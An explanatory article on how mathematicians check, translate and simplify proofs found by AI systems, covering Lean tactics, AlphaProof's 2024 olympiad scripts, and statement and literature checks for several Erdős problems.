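# How mathematicians reconstruct proofs found by AI systems, from the 2024 olympiad to the Erdős problems

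## What an AI-found proof looks like and what it means to reconstruct one

Since 2024, AI systems have found correct proofs of olympiad problems and of open conjectures, many of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in the last century. People cannot always use these proofs as they are. Some came as computer code and others as long, poorly organised prose, so mathematicians had to translate them, shorten them or work out why they succeed. This human work, called reconstruction, turns a machine-found proof into one that people can follow, explain and reuse.

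Mathematicians were reconstructing computer-found proofs before language models existed. On 10 October 1996, EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved Herbert Robbins's 1930s conjecture that commutativity, associativity and one further equation are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The search took about eight days. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how McCune then used EQP's proof to guide a second program, Otter, to a version detailed enough for a very simple program to check. Bernd Dahn published a simplified revision for human readers in 1998, and *The Robbins problem* (Kauffman, 2001) introduced a new notation in which people could fill in and understand the steps of EQP's proof. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, every proof known as of 2000 was still based on EQP's.

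### Proof assistants, Lean and tactics

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user writes the definitions and the theorem in that language and supplies a proof. A core program called the kernel then checks the proof against the rules of a fixed logic. Most of the recent AI cases use a proof assistant called Lean. Its users maintain mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that nobody has to start from the axioms.

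Users rarely write proofs at the level of detail that the kernel checks. They write tactics, which are commands that transform or close the current goal. Suppose the goal is x ≤ z, and the user already has x ≤ y and y ≤ z. The tactic `apply`, together with mathlib's theorem that ≤ is transitive, replaces the goal with two smaller ones, and the two known inequalities close them. A reader can follow such a script almost line by line. Other tactics search automatically and put only the outcome into the proof. The script then contains the tactic's name and perhaps some hints, but no record of the search.

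Tactics need not be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they build. But *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that this check covers only one exact file, relative to a stated logic, set of axioms and version of the library. The check does not establish whether the formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean) matches the question its author meant, or whether the result is new or matters.

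### Four kinds of output

What people have to do with an AI-found proof depends a good deal on the form in which it reaches them.

A Lean script is the most reliable starting point for reconstructing a proof, but it is often hard to read. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind entered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes such scripts. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it searches over possible proof steps in Lean, and each proof that Lean verifies strengthens the language model that guides the next search. Readability plays no part in the training as the company describes it.

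Geometry programs give a list of deductions. Each line states a fact about the diagram and gives the earlier facts and the rule it follows from, for example "A, B, C and D lie on one circle, so these two angles on the same chord are equal". AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's geometry system, combines a language model that proposes extra points for the diagram with a symbolic engine that derives the consequences. Jiang and colleagues classify it separately from general proof assistants because it works in a restricted geometric language. The individual lines are usually within a good school pupil's reach, but the choice of extra points is harder to explain.

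Other AI-found proofs are written in prose by a general-purpose language model and look like mathematics papers. No software has checked any of this prose unless somebody formalizes it, that is, translates it into a language that a proof assistant can check. Google DeepMind itself gives the standard warning that systems working in natural language can produce plausible but wrong steps. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, complains in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read, not even their nominal authors. Readers of a prose proof therefore have to work out what the argument is while also checking whether it is right.

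A bare witness is the shortest output and can be the most baffling. It is an explicit object, such as a number or a function, that proves an existence claim or refutes a general one. An old example, from an ordinary computer search, shows what it is like to receive one. Euler had conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted him with a single line:

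27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the line, but it contains no argument to translate. A mathematician who wants to know why four fifth powers suffice has to start from scratch.

A single proof can take more than one of these forms. For one Erdős problem in early 2026, a chatbot wrote the proof in prose, a second system formally verified it, and a chatbot then wrote up the formal version for people to read.

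### One small proof, in full

Take the fact that a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real numbers a and b. In Lean the theorem and a complete proof fit on two lines:

```
theorem two_squares (a b : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2*a*b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line is the formal statement, where ℝ stands for the real numbers. The second line is the proof. It calls `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities that may contain squares and products, and gives it a hint in square brackets. The hint applies `sq_nonneg`, mathlib's theorem that a square is never negative, to a − b.

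The tactic's work happens out of sight. According to the documentation of Mathlib, it goes roughly like this:

1. The tactic assumes the opposite of the goal, a² + b² < 2ab, and sets out to derive a contradiction.
2. It collects the facts it may use. These include the hint, (a − b)² ≥ 0. The tactic also adds a fact of its own for every square it finds in the goal or the hypotheses (here a² ≥ 0 and b² ≥ 0), and it multiplies pairs of hypotheses together in case a product helps.
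3. It moves everything to one side, which gives a² + b² − 2ab < 0 from the assumption and −(a − b)² ≤ 0 from the hint.
4. It treats a², b² and ab as if they were unrelated unknowns and looks for whole-number multiples of the inequalities whose left sides add up to exactly zero. One copy of each will do here, since (a² + b² − 2ab) − (a² − 2ab + b²) = 0.
5. The same sum must also be less than zero, because one of its parts is. So 0 < 0, which is absurd, and the assumption was false.

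By default, step 4 uses a version of the simplex algorithm, a standard method from linear programming, to look for the multiples. The documentation calls this component an "untrusted oracle". Another tactic confirms that the sum is zero, and the kernel then checks the complete proof. If the oracle made a mistake, the proof would fail, so Lean would not accept a false theorem.

Lean has now certified that the inequality holds for every pair of real numbers. The script contains neither the multiples nor the algebra, so a human reader has to expand the square: (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b². A square cannot be negative, so a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, and adding 2ab to both sides gives the theorem. This is easy for a two-line script, but a long one may call such a tactic dozens of times, on expressions that are tedious to expand by hand.

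Neither the certificate nor the expansion gives any reason for looking at a − b. *C02 Basics*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook, proves the same inequality in a longer, more readable script. The script states a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0 as a separate fact, derives it from the square, and leaves the rest to `linarith`, the simpler tactic on which `nlinarith` builds. The textbook remarks that finding this fact was the only clever step in the proof. The automatic part of `nlinarith` does not routinely supply this step, because it adds facts about squares that already occur in the problem, and (a − b)² occurs only in the hint.

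People who write Lean can find these searches opaque too. In a Lean forum post, *Why does nlinarith succeed?*, Dvořák (2023) reported that the tactic proved 2x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0 but failed on x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, which is (x − 3)² ≥ 0. When he rewrote the left side as that square, it succeeded. It also proved 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 but failed when he changed the 20 to 19. All of these inequalities are true, and after several more attempts he still could not predict which ones the tactic would prove. This is one user's experience with the mathlib of 2023, and later versions may behave differently, but it suggests that a reader learns little about an argument from knowing only that a tactic closed the goal.

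Lean can provide some of the missing information. A variant command, `linarith?`, prints a reduced list of the hypotheses that the final proof used, so a translator can ignore the others. But most of the oracle's search remains hidden, because it runs outside the part of Lean that can print a trace.

### Five aims of reconstruction

Someone reconstructing a proof may have any of several goals, and a rewrite can achieve one and miss the rest. The small inequality is enough to show how these goals differ.

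| Aim | What it asks for | For a² + b² ≥ 2ab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful translation | The machine's own argument in ordinary mathematical language | Suppose a² + b² < 2ab. Add this to (a − b)² ≥ 0 and get 0 < 0. |
| Shorter proof | A correct argument with fewer or simpler steps | a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² ≥ 0 |
| Key idea | The step or viewpoint from which a competent reader could rebuild the rest | The difference between the two sides is a square. |
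| Motivation | A reason to try that step before knowing that it works | The two sides are equal when a = b, so look for something that vanishes there and never goes negative. |
| More general theorem | A wider statement that the same argument proves | For vectors u and v, \|u\|² + \|v\|² ≥ 2u·v, because \|u − v\|² ≥ 0. |

The translation in the first row is a proof by contradiction only because the tactic negates every inequality it has to prove, and a faithful translator keeps that step. The mathematics doesn't call for it, and the one-line proof leaves it out. But the one-line proof is no better motivated than the Lean script, since it still gives no reason for choosing the square.

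A practical test of the key idea is whether a reader can reconstruct the proof from that sentence alone. "The difference is a square" passes, but "Add the two inequalities" fails because it doesn't specify which two. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, applies a similar standard to a much harder formal proof in logic, asking for something that a human can "follow and reproduce". Motivation is harder to assess. The reason in the table is one that a person could have had, not a record of how any person or program actually found the square.

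Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that when a language model gives him an idea, he digests it, tries to understand it, simplifies it and generalizes it. He says that the ideas in many of his recent papers are not his, but that the proofs he writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than what ChatGPT gave him. He is assessing his own work, but his account fairly describes the division of labour in many of the Erdős cases.

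### The order of the work

Mathematicians first check the statement, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and explaining such a proof is wasted effort. They then read the output, which means translating Lean into olympiad mathematics for AlphaProof's scripts and working out what an added point is for in AlphaGeometry's proofs. Next they look for the idea. It may be obscured by bad writing or by heavy machinery where an elementary argument would do, or it may come from a field that specialists in the problem do not normally read. If the output is a bare witness, the idea is missing altogether. They then rewrite the proof, and software can now do some of this work. Finally, they judge whether anybody understands the result, which for some proofs nobody yet does.

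The steps don't always happen in this order. A mathematician who spots the idea early can discard most of the machine's text and write the proof afresh, and sometimes a mathematician returns to the statement while rewriting the proof.

### Main dates, July 2024 to August 2026

The first two dates come from Google DeepMind and the rest from Quanta Magazine.

- 25 July 2024: Google DeepMind announces that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 have solved four of the six problems of that year's olympiad, for 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal.
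- 12 November 2025: the company publishes AlphaProof's method in *Nature*.
- 4 January 2026: by this date Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, have a solution to Erdős problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro.
- May 2026: Price, Barreto, Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others publish a paper that resolves Erdős problem 1196.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that an internal model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
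- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, with solutions to three more of Erdős's problems among them.

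## Checking what was proved before explaining it

Before explaining an AI-found proof, a mathematician has to find out which theorem it proves and whether anybody had already proved that theorem. When news of a machine proof of Erdős problem 124 reached the Lean community's chat forum on 30 November 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for both checks "before everyone goes crazy" (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). In practice, the first check involves both comparing the formal statement with its source and trying small cases, which quickly reveal errors that people miss when they compare by eye.

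Lean's kernel can do none of this work, since it only checks a proof against the formal statement it is given.

### Comparing the statement and trying small cases

A Lean version of an Erdős problem is usually two steps removed from what Erdős wrote. Erdős stated the problem, sometimes in several papers with different wording. Bloom then put it on his website and, according to Quanta Magazine, chose the most sensible reading where Erdős was unclear. Someone else translated the website's version into Lean.

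Errors enter at every stage. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, classifies 291 errors that contributors have noticed and fixed, though others may remain. In 140 of them, the Lean author misstated the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis. In another 103, the author overlooked how Lean treats some object (its natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 within them gives 0). The rest were 9 syntax errors, 23 conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 faults in the written sources, including the vague wording of problem 728.

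A side-by-side reading is the way to find a dropped hypothesis. The reader must also check that the proof file doesn't redefine a term, which would change the theorem's meaning without changing its words. Software such as Comparator helps with this check. If the problem asks for a number or a set, the reader also has to check who supplied the answer, an issue that also comes up with AlphaProof's olympiad solutions. Lean can confirm that an answer is correct, but not that it is informative. For example, "the smallest n with this property" is a correct but uninformative answer to "What is the smallest n with this property?"

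Testing a definition on small cases catches a different kind of error. One definition in the collection said that a polynomial has odd coefficients if its coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every natural number i. The polynomial x + 1 does not satisfy this definition, because its coefficient of x² is 0. No other polynomial satisfies it either, since every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0. Any theorem beginning "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would therefore have been vacuously true.

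Another example comes from Ben Green's list of open problems. Green asks whether two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, must have some sum a + b that is composite. He meant large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. That version is false, because for N = 1 the sets A = B = {1} give only the sum 2, which is prime.

The kernel would have accepted a proof of the first theorem and a disproof of the second, and both would have been valid. Contributors have therefore written small theorems to test their definitions, 2,144 so far. Google DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on the collection to try to prove and refute the statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the results mostly expose faulty statements. A surprisingly quick proof of an old problem is therefore a good reason to check the problem's statement for errors.

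These precautions don't remove every error. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Three of those were weaker than their sources, which is the dangerous kind of error because a system can then get credit for proving less than people wanted.

### Erdős problem 124

Problem 124 concerns sums of powers. It starts with several different whole numbers, each at least 3, that serve as bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of one number for each base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1.

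A number whose base-d digits are all 0 or 1 is a sum of distinct powers of d. The question is therefore whether the powers 1, d, d², … of all the bases, each used at most once, can add up to every large integer.

The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement from the Google DeepMind collection to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system built by the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle returned a Lean proof that the answer is yes. The formal statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it, so the proof also holds without it.

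The important mismatch was between two versions of the problem in Erdős's own papers. When he posed it in 1996 with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Li, the powers of each base d had to start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1, rather than at 1, and the bases could have no common factor. Erdős left out these conditions when he repeated the problem in two collections in 1997, and Aristotle proved this easier version. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, pointing out that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion.

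Brown's criterion concerns a list of whole numbers that starts with 1 and never decreases. If each number is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once. To see why, suppose the entries so far add up to S and can make every total from 0 to S. Adding a new entry x to those totals gives every total from x to x + S. Since x is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the old totals and the new ones.

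The powers in the easier problem satisfy this condition:

1. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let x be the next one to be added.
2. For a base d, the powers already in the list are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ for some m. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The next power of that base, dᵐ, is still waiting, so it is at least x. The sum in step 2 is therefore at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
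4. Add this up over all the bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, so the powers already listed add up to at least x − 1. Hence x is at most 1 more than their sum.

The argument only just works for two copies of base 3. (The problem asks for different bases, but the argument doesn't require them.) The list of powers is 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, …, and each new power of 3 is exactly 1 more than the sum of all the terms before it. For example, 9 = (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) + 1. To write 5 as a sum of terms from the list, take its base-3 form, 12₃, and split the digit 2 into 1 + 1. This gives 11₃ + 01₃ = (3 + 1) + 1. The same method works for any number.

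The argument covers every positive integer, although the problem asked only about sufficiently large ones. This difference might have made someone suspicious of the statement. Trying small cases would have revealed it early, because there are no exceptions for the bases 3, 4 and 7.

The 1996 version does have gaps. If the powers start at d itself, the same bases give 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, which cannot add up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Brown's criterion fails at the first entry, and the hard part is showing that the gaps eventually stop. The condition on common factors is also necessary, because two copies of base 3 would make only multiples of 3 in this version. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the collection's page for the problem, now gives the two versions as separate theorems.

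Bloom's first reaction, which Hacker News users copied from his website's forum, was that if something so simple worked, the four mathematicians who wrote the 1996 paper would surely have spotted it. Normally he would have suspected a hidden error in the proof, but because Lean had checked it, he looked at the statement instead. He proposed keeping the problem open with the missing condition restored. Alexeev agreed, saying that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

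Bloom also warned against describing the problem as open for 30 years, because he had not tried it himself and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. A forum user soon wrote out a very short proof of the easier version for human readers, which left little to reconstruct.

### Searching the literature

Even if a formal statement matches the original problem, the result may already have been proved. Mathlib is little help in finding an earlier proof, because it covers only a small part of published mathematics.

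In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted the mistake and most of the posts disappeared.

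The search itself was useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney list the ten problems under previously published solutions. They note that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems that others had already solved.

An AI system produced a real proof of Problem 281, and an older proof surfaced afterwards. The problem concerns an infinite list of increasing whole numbers, called moduli. For each modulus, one chooses a remainder and removes every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the modulus. Suppose that, for every choice of remainders, the surviving integers have density zero, meaning that they make up a vanishing share of all integers. The question is whether, for any positive share, such as 1%, some finite number of moduli is enough to bring the survivors below it, with the same number working for every choice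 of remainders.

GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 that there is. Such a proof can go wrong when it swaps limits. Suppose that for n = 1, 2, 3, … we remove the positive integers whose remainder on division by 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ. The steps remove a third of all positive integers, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, so more than half survive any finite number of steps. Yet no integer m survives every step, because m is removed once 2ⁿ exceeds it. Hacker News users found this gap in a proof that one of them had obtained from another model, DeepSeek. Tao wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro's avoidance of such errors impressed him more than its method, and he listed the result on his wiki as perhaps the clearest case so far of its kind.

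He soon moved it to another section. While checking references, he found that the result follows from a theorem of C. A. Rogers and a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős. Rogers's theorem shows that, for given moduli, the surviving share is largest when every remainder is 0, which means striking out the multiples of each modulus. It is therefore enough to consider that case. Davenport and Erdős had shown that the limits can be swapped there, so if striking out the multiples of all the moduli leaves density zero, the share left by the first k moduli tends to zero as k grows.

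### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often these problems arise. Between 2 and 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own prose proofs, and 212 answers passed. Human mathematicians cut these down to 27 for specialists to examine. In the final count the team set 12 of the 212 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

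| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

About four in five of the correct proofs were proofs of the wrong statement. Some of the listed problems were faulty. The team had also not given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's website, and it often interpreted a technical term in a different but legitimate sense. Better instructions might have prevented many of these misreadings.

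The 6.5% is a share of the answers that had already passed Aletheia's own check. The 13 answers cover under 2% of the 700 problems. The study does not report how many correct answers were discarded. Most of the first human graders were not specialists, and they worked quickly.

Only 5 of the 13 seemed to be new, and 3 of those settled just one part of a problem. For another 5, Aletheia had found an existing solution. For the remaining 3, it had worked out a proof that people later found in the literature. One of these was for problem 397, which Aletheia answered with a counterexample. The problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another of the 3, problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing.

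Feng and colleagues had at one point counted 9 new solutions. They say that searching the literature and establishing what Erdős meant took longer than any other step, and that their count of new results is at best an upper bound. The categories are hard to apply consistently even within their paper, where the text includes problem 281 among results already in the literature but a table still classes it as an autonomous resolution.

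Comparing the statement with one source may not be enough either. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75, which is about infinite graphs that need uncountably many colours. Bloom's website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated it there. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

Formalizing a problem sometimes helps with these difficulties, although Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with any of them. Their conclusion is true of the kernel's check, but when people tried to write problem 978 in Lean, they found that it needed several more hypotheses, and the informal version now includes them.

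### When a human proof already exists

For problem 992, Aletheia correctly cited a 1994 paper by István Berkes and Walter Philipp, then explained at length why it answered the question. Feng and colleagues deleted the explanation because the original paper already contained it. The 1994 paper gives readers the argument from people who understood it, along with related results and the right names to credit. A reconstruction would at best reproduce that argument, and it might present an old theorem as new.

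The earlier proof can also be the better explanation. For problem 281, it combines two theorems, one that finds the worst choice of remainders and one that handles that case. A number theorist can remember both. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof takes a rather different approach, using ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Someone might still rewrite it to learn how ergodic theory applies to such questions, but nobody needs it to understand why the result is true.

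This holds only when the earlier work proves the same theorem. Related work, such as Carl Pomerance's for problem 728, can show where an argument came from, but mathematicians still have to write out the proof.

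## Reading AlphaProof's Lean solutions to the 2024 olympiad

There is little doubt about what a solution to an olympiad problem proves, because a committee words the problems carefully. The committee also drops any that are too close to a known problem and has its own solutions before the contest begins. Readers of AlphaProof's July 2024 solutions can therefore start with the Lean code and compare it with human solutions to the same problems.

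AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and problem 2, in number theory. Only five contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former olympiad gold medallists, gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal.

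The AI systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas Google DeepMind reports that its systems took up to three days on some problems. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5 is about a snail looking for a safe path across a grid of hidden monsters. The team apparently needed more than a day just to state it in Lean, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the Lemmata blog.

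### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof treats a Lean proof as a game for one player. The position is the list of goals that remain, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals are left. The method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A search goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network reads the current goal and proposes some tactics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper of 2025, set the number at six.
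2. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain.
3. The network estimates how promising each new position is, and the search spends more time on the better ones.
4. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search has to prove both parts.
5. When no goals remain, the successful tactics make up the script.

The network first learned tactics from about 300,000 examples in mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic that someone had applied to it. It then trained on its own attempts at millions of problems. In half of those attempts it tried to disprove the statement.

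AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. A variation might restrict the claim to even numbers.

Hubert and colleagues tested this extra training on a collection of olympiad problems in Lean. With 12 chip-hours of ordinary search per problem, AlphaProof solved 53.1% of the algebra problems and 61.3% of the number theory problems. With the extra training and 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 72.6% and 75.7%. The second setting used a thousand times as much computing, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. Even in that setting, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, which is consistent with its two failures in 2024.

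### Who supplied the answers

All three problems AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. The published Lean theorem for problem 6 already contains the answer, 2. Some commenters on the LessWrong post *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International* took this to mean that people had told AlphaProof what to prove.

Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, announced the results on the Lean community's chat forum and confirmed there that the theorem had a blank where the answer belonged (Wieser, 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*). Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, proposed hundreds of candidates with the help of Python code, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread opened by Wieser (2025). Gowers explained on Twitter that many of the guesses were equivalent, and that the system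 ruled out many more with simple counterexamples before working on a shortlist.

The system as a whole therefore found the answers itself, but it guessed them outside the Lean script. A reader of the script sees only the guess that survived, not how anyone might have arrived at it.

### What Lean experts saw in the scripts

Experienced Lean users began reading the scripts within an hour of Wieser's announcement. Floris van Doorn, one of the first, called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing".

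He noticed that the script for problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, which appears there as `(10)+2`. Induction normally proves a claim about every whole number n. The user proves the claim for n = 0 (the base case) and then shows that each case implies the next (the induction step). But the theorem in problem 2 has nothing to do with the number 12, so both parts concern the same unchanged theorem. If someone began the proof of a² + b² ≥ 2ab in this way, Lean would ask for two things:

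- Base case: prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab.
- Induction step: assume that a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab.

AlphaProof's script does all the mathematics in the base case. The induction step is then trivial, because its goal is the same as its assumption. A person would close it with the tactic `assumption`, but the script uses `congr 26`. A translator can delete the induction. Van Doorn concluded that a contestant would probably get full marks for a proof like this, since olympiad markers forgive irrelevant material if the right argument is also there.

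Smaller oddities include redundant symbols. Where a person would write `u (-a)` for the function u applied to −a, one script has `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`. The arrow normally converts a number from one type to another, but here the number already has the right type, and van Doorn pointed out that the two @ signs do nothing either. Such symbols slow down readers, who have to check that they do nothing before ignoring them.

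The steps also come in an unfamiliar order. Jireh Loreaux, another Lean user, noted how often the scripts use `suffices`. This tactic replaces the goal with a new statement B, once the user has shown that B implies the old goal. The reader learns what follows from B before seeing why B is true, so after several such steps the argument reads backwards. Kevin Lacker suggested that AlphaProof leaves the tactics in the order it found them, whereas a person might rearrange them.

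Loreaux was also impressed by the tactic calls, some of which give `nlinarith` hints that themselves need proof. Hubert and colleagues print a good example, AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad. The problem takes numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

The script has only two steps. The first applies the weighted AM-GM inequality, which gives aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². A reader can recognise this step from the name of the mathlib theorem. The second is a single call to `nlinarith`, which must prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1.

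Four of its hints apply `pow_three`, the fact that x³ = x · (x · x), to a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. Although this identity is trivial, the hints probably help because each contains a square that `nlinarith` would not otherwise have used.

None of this gives the reader an argument for the second step. One way to supply it is to compare the product with (a + b + c + d)³, which is 1. Because a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d,

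- a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d)
- b²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d)
- c²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d)
- d²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d)

The right-hand sides add up to the expansion of (a + b + c + d)³ minus the terms with three different variables, such as 6abc. Those terms are positive, so the product is less than 1.

### Why the pointless steps survive

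The induction on 12 barely hinders the search. Its base case is the same goal as before, so a promising position stays promising, and one more tactic closes the extra case. Lacker compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would play pointless moves once it was winning.

*AlphaProof and the IMO* attributes the ugly code to AlphaProof's having correctness as its only objective. This is an outsider's inference, and it seems slightly too strong, because the search settings in the *Nature* paper's supplement include a discount of 0.99 on the value of a position. If this works as discounts usually do in reinforcement learning, a proof one step further away is worth about 1% less, so the search would mildly favor fewer tactics. But that would not remove stray symbols inside a tactic, and it might even lead AlphaProof to pack more into each call.

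Myers suggested instead that AlphaProof's useless steps might work like filler text. Language models sometimes do better when they produce such text before an answer, as though it gave them more time to work on the problem. If AlphaProof's steps serve the same purpose, they would show which parts of the problem were hard for the system. Nobody in the thread tested the idea, so for now a translator has no reason to preserve the steps.

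The version that Google DeepMind released in 2024 is easier to follow than AlphaProof's original output because Lean experts had added comments in English. One of the experts said the proofs were otherwise "a bit annoying to understand". The *Nature* paper prints essentially the same code without the comments. According to Wieser, the team removed them so that each proof would fit on a page. The forum users were already arguing about whether software could tidy such scripts automatically.

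### Problem 2 in full

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually settles on a fixed value g as n increases. The pair a = b = 1 works because the divisor is always 2, and the solution must show that no other pair does.

The proof uses remainders. Two numbers are congruent modulo M, written ≡, if they leave the same remainder when divided by M. By Euler's theorem, if a and M have no common factor other than 1, then a raised to the power φ(M) is congruent to 1 modulo M, where φ(M) is how many of the numbers from 1 to M have no common factor with M other than 1.

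1. Let M = ab + 1. A common factor of a and M would also divide M − ab, which is 1, so a and M have no common factor. The same goes for b and M.
2. Modulo M, ab ≡ −1. This makes b minus the inverse of a, or b ≡ −a⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by a.
3. Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of φ(M). By Euler's theorem aⁿ · a ≡ 1, so aⁿ ≡ a⁻¹ and aⁿ + b ≡ a⁻¹ − a⁻¹ = 0. In the same way bⁿ + a ≡ 0. So M divides both terms, and therefore divides g.
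4. Since the common divisor stays at g from some point on, M must divide both terms for every large n. Now choose a large n that is a multiple of φ(M). Then aⁿ ≡ 1 and bⁿ ≡ 1, so M divides both b + 1 and a + 1.
5. Hence ab + 1 is at most a + 1, which forces b = 1. It is also at most b + 1, which forces a = 1.

The pair a = 2, b = 3 shows why other pairs fail. Here M = 7 and φ(M) = 6. At n = 5 the two terms are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. Both terms are divisible by 7 again at n = 11 and every six terms after that, so their greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

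*IMO 2024 N4 (P2)*, one of several Lean proofs of the problem by people, also uses just two exponents. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, uses three. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, also provides what the steps above lack, a reason to think of ab + 1. He imagines putting n = −1 into the two terms:

1/a + b = (ab + 1)/a and 1/b + a = (ab + 1)/b

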